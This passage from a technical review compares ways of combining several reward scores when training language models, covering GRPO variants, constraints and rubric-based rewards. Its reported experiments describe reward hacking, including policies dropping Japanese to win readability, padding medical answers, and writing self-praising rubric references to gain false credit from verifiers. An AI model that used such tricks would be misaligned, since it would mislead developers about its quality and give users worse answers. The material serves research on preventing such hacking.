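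*MO-GRPO* includes a translation experiment that shows how badly a policy can go wrong when the combined score is unbalanced. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its answers, in simple English, scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, not far below the 0.69 for accuracy that an actual Japanese translation scored. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each policy's translations with the starting model's.

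| Policy | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO with normalised scores | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The two other models in the English-to-Japanese test didn't fail as badly, but GPT-4o-mini preferred their translations more often when the scores were normalised.

### When one score is easier to raise

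A score can also dominate because it is easier to raise. *COPO* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of rewarding a model for both correct reasoning and correct formatting. The starting model can follow the format much more easily than it can reason, so training quickly improves the format and neglects the reasoning. Once the answers to a question all get the same rewards, GRPO has no differences left to learn from, and training stalls.

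For example, suppose a policy answers correctly 2% of the time and uses the right format 50% of the time, and GRPO samples eight answers to each question. The format score will vary within about 99% of groups, but the correctness score will vary within only about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, the correctness score has no effect on training, whatever its weight.

Normalising can't separate answers that all have the same score, but it does make rare successes count for more. The only correct answer in a group of eight gets a normalised correctness score of about 2.5, while a well-formatted answer gets about 0.9 for format if four of the eight are well formatted.

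Han and colleagues make an argument but don't test it, since their main experiments reward only correctness. Which score is easy to raise also depends on the model. When they added a small format reward for two weaker base models, neither learned to follow the format.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem directly. Its method normalises each reward within its group, adds the results and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. In an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, one answer fails both. GRPO gives the pair rewards of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer passes one or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 if the other answer passes one, but −1.41 and 1.41 if it passes both, so passing both earns more. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO's update depends only on the total reward, regardless of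 how an answer earned it.

Averaged over five runs on a tool-use test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 32.8% accurate when trained with GDPO and 30.2% accurate with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In programming, with three rewards, the two methods produced code that passed similar numbers of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

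Separate normalisation didn't stop the easy reward from dominating at first. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of no more than 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO.

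Lowering the weight of the length reward did not work reliably. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. A conditional reward, which counted length only if the answer was correct, worked better in the same tests.

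| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward made the model more accurate than before training. The size of the gain is uncertain because that year's AIME has just 30 problems. On four other sets of problems, adding the condition to GDPO changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 percentage points.

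The conditional reward also doesn't satisfy an assumption behind the counterexample in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, that swapping two scores leaves the total unchanged. Correctness earns a reward by itself but brevity doesn't, so a policy can't gain reward by writing short wrong answers.

But a condition increases the reward gained by inflating the correctness score. Suppose completeness and conciseness count only when correctness is at least 0.5. Answer B then gets 0.2 if its correctness score is accurate and 2.9 if its confident tone inflates that score. The gain is 2.7, compared with 0.7 under the plain sum. Liu and colleagues could use a condition safely because they checked each result against a known answer, but a developer whose correctness score comes from a trained head doesn't have that check.

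Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If eight answers are equally concise but their conciseness scores range from 0.70 to 0.72 by chance, normalising makes those differences count as much as real differences in correctness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for a single reward, and reports that with a Bradley–Terry score as the reward, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of answers. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-use test, ordinary GRPO without the division produced a model that never used the correct format. A developer should therefore check how much of a score's variation is noise, for example by scoring paraphrases of the same answer.

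*CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary total of the attribute scores but changes the number that GRPO divides it by, so that a score with large values no longer controls the size of the update. This changes how strongly training reinforces the answers within a group but not their ranking, which a high-variance score still mostly determines.

### Rewarding only the lowest score

The minimum rule is

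R(x, y) = min( s₁(x, y), …, s_K(x, y) )

Using the lowest attribute score as the reward discourages a policy from sacrificing any one attribute, because no other score can make up for the loss. The policy can still gain reward through tricks that raise the lowest score. If a confident tone adds 0.3 to the correctness score, it raises the reward by the full 0.3 when correctness is the lowest score by at least that much, but by only 0.15 under a weighted sum with a correctness weight of 0.5. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on one score at a time, which makes any flaw in that score matter more.

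The scores also need a common scale. If conciseness scores are usually lower than the others, conciseness will nearly always be the minimum, and the policy will be trained almost entirely to be brief. Normalising the scores on a fixed set of answers reduces this problem, but it assumes that an average score represents the same standard for every attribute.

Taking the minimum is also noisier than taking the mean. Suppose three qualities are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a variance of σ². The mean then has a variance of 0.33σ², and the minimum has a variance of 0.56σ². If one quality is clearly the lowest, the minimum has that score's full variance of σ². And if one head occasionally gives good answers very low scores, the combined scores for those answers will also be very low, whatever the other heads give.

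Taking the minimum can also slow learning, because raising any score except the lowest doesn't change the reward. For answer A, raising completeness from 0.7 to 1.0 leaves the reward at 0.7. Under GRPO, if every answer to a hard question scores 0 for correctness, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. A sum would still reward the more complete answers, but this also lets an easy score dominate.

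Coste and colleagues' success with the minimum doesn't settle whether it suits attribute scores. Their five reward models all estimated the same overall quality, so one low score was a reason to doubt the four high ones. But a low score for completeness is no reason to doubt a high score for correctness, because the answer may be correct but incomplete.

### Treating scores as chances of being good

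Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a rule that is less severe than the minimum:

R(x, y) = Σₖ ln σ( rₖ(x, y) − cₖ(x) )

Here rₖ is the answer's Bradley–Terry score for quality k, and cₖ is the score of a reference answer to the same question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(rₖ − cₖ) is the probability that a judge prefers the answer to the reference on that quality. Wang and colleagues count the answer as good on that quality if the judge prefers it.

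One way to combine the attribute scores is to add the logarithms of the chances that the answer is good on each attribute. This formula follows from the effect of training with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the average of R, the combined score, minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/λ). If λ is 1 and the developer wants to multiply each probability by the chance that the answer is good, R has to be the logarithm of that chance. The chance that an answer is good on every attribute is the product of the separate chances, so their logarithms add, provided that the judgements are independent for any given answer. A halo effect breaks this assumption.

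The sum of logarithms in the first example is the same rule, with each score treated as the chance of beating a reference answer. Answer A has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 chance of being good in all three ways, and B has a 0.2 chance.

Wang and colleagues give an example comparing this rule with adding the raw scores. One answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two answers have the same raw total, so with λ = 1, training on it would multiply their probabilities by the same factor. With transformed scores, the factor for the balanced answer would be 1.8 times as large as the other's.

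The transformation also limits how much the reward grows when an already high score rises further. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 with the raw score, but only by about 1.01 with the transformed one. In general, a small increase in rₖ raises the reward by that increase times 1 − σ(rₖ − cₖ). For answer B, this factor is 0.8 for correctness and almost zero for the other two qualities.

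Transforming the scores this way discourages the model being trained from neglecting weak qualities or inflating strong ones to extremes. The model can still benefit from tricks that raise a score from well below the reference, because the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw one there.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used PPO to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained on each score alone. At every KL divergence from the starting model, policies trained on transformed scores beat that model more often than policies trained on raw scores did, according to both a larger reward model and a separately prompted PaLM 2. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score also learned to write lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score learned to tell users to consult a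 doctor, therapist or other professional. Both behaviors were much less common with transformed scores.

For the combined test, the researchers compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. An answer won if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often under best-of-n, up to n = 191 (a KL of 4.26), and under PPO. The researchers attribute its lead at low KL mainly to better balance, since the policy has had little chance to hack either score. At high KL, the weighted sum's win rate fell while the transformed sum kept a large lead.

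This is some of the best evidence for a non-linear rule, but the larger reward model was the only judge in the combined test. It had learned from the same preference dataset as the models used for training, so it may share some of their errors.

The method also depends on choosing suitable reference scores. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each question. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations of "I can't answer that". Setting the reference to zero for every question gave worse results than using raw scores, because a Bradley–Terry score has no meaning by itself. The reward levels off before the answers are good enough if the reference is too low, and the transformation has hardly any effect if it is too high.

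### Proxy points and constraints

Under all the rules so far, raising one of an answer's scores never lowers its reward. A developer can instead set a target for each score and stop rewarding increases beyond it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the best target a proxy point, the value beyond which raising the score lowers the reference score.

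They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two scores that compare the model's line with the one a person had written. METEOR measures how closely the words and phrasing match. The intent score uses a classifier to check whether the lines have the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information.

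The reference score was an average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the human line and three of the variety and length of the model's text. The researchers chose these measures because they rose and then fell as training maximised either METEOR or intent. The measures were not meant to represent human preferences, so the experiment tests whether a method can avoid a known decline, not whether it produces better conversation.

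To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one score at a time using PPO with no KL penalty and five random seeds per score. They plotted the reference score against METEOR in one set of runs and against intent in the other. The peak of each curve gave the proxy point for that score.

The two scores are correlated, so raising one can change the best value for the other. The researchers pooled the runs and fitted a curved surface that predicted the reference score from both scores. The surface's highest point gave a pair of joint proxy points, which differed from the proxy points found separately. In later tests, policies trained towards the joint points got higher reference scores than those trained towards the separate ones. A developer who tests each attribute alone may therefore set the wrong limits. The joint points are still estimates, because they come from the fitted surface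 and no run reached them.

Moskovitz and colleagues then compared five ways of training on the two scores.

| Method | Aim of training |
|---|---|
| PPO | The highest weighted sum, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Scores close to their proxy points, with fixed weights |
| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum, with each score at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | The lowest KL, with each score at or above its proxy point |
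| ξ-PPO | The lowest KL, with each score at its proxy point |

The last three use Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that training adjusts as it goes. For μ-PPO, the objective is

−KL(policy, starting model) + Σₖ μₖ (Sₖ − θₖ)

where Sₖ is the policy's average for score k, θₖ is its proxy point and μₖ is its multiplier. The policy changes to increase this quantity, while the multipliers change to reduce it. If the average METEOR score is 0.20 and its proxy point is 0.23, its multiplier rises and METEOR counts for more. Once the average passes 0.23, the multiplier falls, and training concentrates on the other score or on keeping the KL low. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can also become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it overshoots.

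The two methods that minimised KL, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, reached the highest reference scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. The researchers gave PPO ten runs to find good weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. When they trained for three times as long, with PPO's weights still tuned for the shorter run, ξ-PPO's reference score was more stable than PPO's.

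The constraints mostly worked as intended. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why the method finished slightly behind. All-PPO kept both scores below their limits but did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because its training was less stable.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, ξ-PPO's reference score improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, the policy pushed the scores past their useful range, which hurt the reference score.

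Finding the targets took many runs, so the researchers also tried adjusting them during a single, longer run. Their method trains the policy to reach a set of targets, checks the reference score and uses a search algorithm called Nelder–Mead to choose the next set. It performed well with much less total training, although it sometimes settled on targets that were only locally best. When the researchers added BLEU as a third score, the method also beat PPO with one-third of the training steps. However, BLEU was one of the six measures in the reference score, so that test is a weaker check on reward hacking.

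These results come from one small model and two simple scores. A correctness head may not have a stable proxy point, especially if the best limit differs between medical questions and requests for poems. The method also needs reference scores throughout the search. If each check requires doctors to grade hundreds of answers, finding the proxy points could cost more than the training itself.

A policy can also hack a target for the average score in two ways. It can offset a bad score on one answer with a high score on another, as in the mixture of precise and thorough answers. It can also reach the target with a trick such as sounding confident, which minimising the KL may favour if it takes a smaller change from the starting model than getting the facts right. A limit then caps how much the policy can gain from the trick, but it also stops training from rewarding real improvements beyond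 that point.

Under GRPO, constraints require normalising each score before adding them together. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer adds the scores first, a multiplier's real effect depends on how much its score varies. For a pass-or-fail check, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers fail but only 0.1 when 1% do, so in the second case the same multiplier has a fifth of the effect relative to the others. Changing one multiplier also alters the influence of them all. Normalising each score first removes this distortion. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) adds that normalising isn't enough to enforce a threshold if the multipliers are fixed, because training then settles on whatever trade-off those multipliers imply.

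Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a simple grid game, a driving simulation and mathematics problems. It satisfied its constraints better than the alternatives did and performed the main task at least as well. In the grid game, the constraints were based on facts, such as whether the agent had stepped on lava, that are much harder to fake than a high score from a correctness head.

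## What happened when policies were trained on lists of criteria

The direct comparisons of split and single scores used at most 14 attributes and fairly short optimisation. Rubric training uses longer lists of criteria and optimises against them much harder. Developers use it for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 12,519 medical prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes, so a verifier scored about a million answers. That scale makes rubric training the largest recent test of attribute scores under strong optimisation.

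Trained heads score the same few qualities for every prompt, whereas an expert or a language model writes each rubric for one prompt. A verifier then checks the answer against each written criterion. The same verifier usually marks the whole list, often in a single call, so one weakness in the verifier can affect many criteria.

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖgₖ / Σₖ wₖ

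Here gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks criterion k as met and 0 otherwise. The table applies an invented rubric to the ibuprofen question. This time the long answer mentions both risks but concludes that the combination is fine.

| Criterion | Weight | Short and right | Long, with a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | Met |
| Warns that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys | 5 | Met | Met |
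| Suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol | 3 | Met | Met |
| Does not say that the combination is fine | 7 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The dangerous answer would also get 1.00 if the verifier wrongly marked the last criterion as met, or if nobody had written that criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems.

### Credit that better judges refuse

Their policy was the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained using GRPO and a small KL penalty. They ran the training twice on the medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts, changing only the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

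A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference score. The panel marked the same answers against the same criteria, and a criterion counted as met only if all three models agreed. Any gap between the proxy and reference scores therefore comes from the verdicts, not the rubric. Before training, the researchers compared each verifier's verdicts with the panel's majority view.

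| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

To track hacking during training, they saved the policy every 25 steps and tested it on 300 held-out prompts per subject. Their exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the verifier credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint:

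exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits criteria with a total weight of 50, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 20 of that, the rate is 40%.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
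| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the new credit was for things the panel said weren't there. This also happened with larger policies. In medicine, that share also started near 39% for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The trend in the rate is more informative than its level, because even a policy that learned nothing would have a rate above zero, as its answers and the verifier's verdicts vary from one checkpoint to the next. The rate is also a share, so it can rise because real improvements become rarer, without any increase in false ones. The reference score suggests that this partly explains the rise. In the weak medical run, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

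Results were similar on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The panel can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts' verdicts, using a measure that averages performance on passes and fails. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By that measure, the strong verifier was as good as the panel, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been deserved. The weak verifier was clearly worse, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

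### How verifiers give false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The ibuprofen examples in this table are invented to match the groups' definitions.

| Failure | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
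|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Warns about blood pressure and the kidneys | A warning about blood pressure only |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the patient should ask a pharmacist | Advice to ask a pharmacist, with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the combination can strain the kidneys | A remark that ibuprofen can upset the stomach |

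The verifiers gave partial credit even though they were instructed to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with any verifier, although the researchers didn't test this.

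These cases depend on the panel being right. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested false credit more directly. They took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything a chosen criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and left the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini's verdict therefore depended only slightly on whether the required content was there. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left some of that content in, the true rates of false credit are lower, but incomplete editing would have to be very common to explain the measured rates.

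In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule differs by region. The criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, and the verifier gave the response full credit.

A policy can also win credit just by claiming to deserve it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that first learned from answers a teacher had written to satisfy the rubrics, and was then trained on science rubrics with reinforcement learning. By step 600, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised their own correctness and structure. When the researchers regraded these answers with the same verifier, but told it not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A policy that had instead first learned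 from a teacher's feedback on its own answers used such phrases in 1.7% of its answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. How a policy is trained before reinforcement learning can therefore affect which tricks are available to be reinforced. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produced this kind of hacking on purpose by planting known biases in the verifier.

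### What the rubrics left out

A perfect verifier would stop all of this, but it could still reward bad answers if the rubric left something out. To test for that, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it.

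The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, both methods had a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the starting model when not using it.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

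| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and everything else fell, with conciseness falling by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of something, such as an error or an invented detail, held only 8.6%. An answer that met every presence criterion and failed every absence criterion would still get a reward of about 0.90.

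During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13 percentage points to the reward and the second subtracts about 0.2. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers as slightly less safe. This resembles what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved about omitted attributes, except that these rubrics did include some of the neglected qualities but gave them very little weight.

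In both subjects, the overall rating that judges gave without a rubric fell in every run, but it fell much less with the strong verifier. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the drop shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

However, the judges without a rubric were also given criteria. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also rated five named qualities before giving an overall score. The experiment therefore compares a long list written for each prompt with a short general list, and doesn't show that a single overall judgement is safer than a list. It is still strong evidence that the rubrics missed serious faults, because all three judges found the same losses in conciseness, relevance and factual correctness.

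The result was milder on HealthBench, whose more balanced rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria. On its prompts, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the starting model's, and verdicts with and without a rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original prompts. But these rubrics were not used in training, so the result can't show that training on balanced rubrics reduces hacking.

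The evidence about causes is also only correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained policy may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the mix of criteria made answers shorter, and they trained each policy only once, so an unknown amount of the difference between runs is due to chance. All the judges were language models, which may miss the same problems as the verifiers.

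For a developer choosing between split and single scores, the study's most important omission is that it trained no policy on a single overall score, so we can't tell whether that would have been better or worse. GPT-4o-mini might have rewarded long, confident answers just as much without a list of criteria.

### Rubrics against a single overall score

Two earlier studies did train policies on single scores as well as lists of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge read the question and answer and gave one score from 1 to 10. In the others, it also read a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, then either marked each criterion separately, for a weighted sum, or gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

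Reading the rubric and giving one score worked best, with relative gains over the simplest version of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A separate test with 3,500 training prompts shows where the HealthBench gain came from.

| What the judge read besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
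| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In every row, the reward was a single score from a single judgement. So the table shows that telling the judge what to look for helps, but it gives no evidence that splitting the score does. The separate verdicts with fixed weights did somewhat worse than the single score informed by the rubric. Another version used the same general criteria for every prompt, such as concision and correct information. It is the closest of these rewards to a set of attribute heads, and it also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

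These comparisons measure final quality, not reward hacking. Gunjal and colleagues compared finished policies and didn't track a proxy score and an independent reference score during training. HealthBench is also a weak check for reward hacking, because its rubrics mostly reward the presence of content and GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy gained on HealthBench while its answers got worse in other ways. The multiple-choice result is more independent, but it can't show whether a policy's written answers have become padded.

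Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the list in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They sampled two answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used one of five scores to choose the better answer, and trained the model directly on the resulting pairs. Three of the scores came from the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which gave either one overall score, separate scores for four fixed qualities, or a score for each item on a checklist written for the prompt. Small programs also checked some checklist items, such as word counts. The other two scores came from Skywork, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, the multi-attribute model with 8 billion. IFEval and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions.

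| Score used to choose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Judge, checklist for each prompt | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |

The checklist beat the overall score from the same judge by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 8.0 on the other. The four fixed qualities did slightly worse than the overall score on IFEval but better on InFoBench. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, writing criteria for each prompt accounts for more of the gain than splitting the score does. However, training on Skywork's choices produced much better results than the checklist did on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

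This experiment also measured final quality. It was a mild test of resistance to hacking because all the answers came from the starting model before training began, so any new trick the policy learned during training was never scored. Even so, Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of hacking in early runs, when models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They then added one requirement to every checklist to address this, but didn't report how often the problem occurred before or after the change.

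Both studies support using rubrics to get better answers, but neither shows that a list of criteria is harder to hack than a single score from the same judge.

### Dropping criteria at random

Changing which criteria count during training might keep a policy from learning a trick that the same criterion would otherwise reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All answers to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The verifier already marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

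On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours. It only adds noise, and the amount depends on how an answer earned its lead. Let f be the chance of dropping a criterion, and δₖ the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and its group's average. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout adds a variance of

f(1 − f) Σₖ wₖ²δₖ²

to the answer's lead. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With f at 0.5, the added variance is 25 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second. Noisy rewards teach more slowly, so training should be slower to learn a trick that works on only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it. It also implies a weakness. A trick that wins credit on many criteria at once, such as claiming to have met them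 all, gives a steady lead that dropout would barely disturb.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested every 20 steps on new prompts with new rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the reference score. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. False credit is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | False credit, steps 400–600 |
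|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout made the decline smaller but hardly raised the peak. In science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who used a reference score to stop at the peak would have reached 67.5% without dropout, ten points more than the dropout runs averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no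 longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

The science gains of six to seven points are large, but the medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, while the single run with no criteria dropped averaged 23.2%. The three-point difference between the two identical runs is larger than any medical gain for the 8-billion-parameter model.

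Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy often stays in the reward when the other is dropped. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises that to 50%. In the six comparisons the researchers report, grouping raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Any one of these gains could again be due to chance, but all six comparisons showed a gain.

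They also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differed most. In medicine, this gave a late reference score of 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. One explanation they suggest is that the weighting focuses training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

The reference score in all these tests is still a rubric score. It can detect false credit, but if an answer is bloated in a way that neither rubric mentions, dropout could fail to reduce the bloat and the test wouldn't show it.

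### Updating the criteria during training

Fan and Yoon instead change the reward during training as the policy's mistakes become visible. For each criterion, their verifier scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites criteria whose wording is unclear. It keeps a rewrite only if the verdicts on held-out answers then agree better with those of a panel of stronger judges. The system changed 45.2% of the criteria in the HealthBench training set.

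The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over GRPO and a fixed judge across three models. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also froze the wording and weights of the criteria while keeping the rest of the method. The table gives the results on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions and on a dental X-ray reading test, which used the image version of the same model.

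| Training method | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed judge | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Full method, with wording and weights frozen | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| Full method | 13.0 | 26.4 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.3 | 25.7 |

With the criteria frozen, the rest of the method did no better than ordinary GRPO, so updating the criteria seems essential to the gain. But Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm instead, did about as well as the full method. Each result comes from one run, so small differences in the table mean little.

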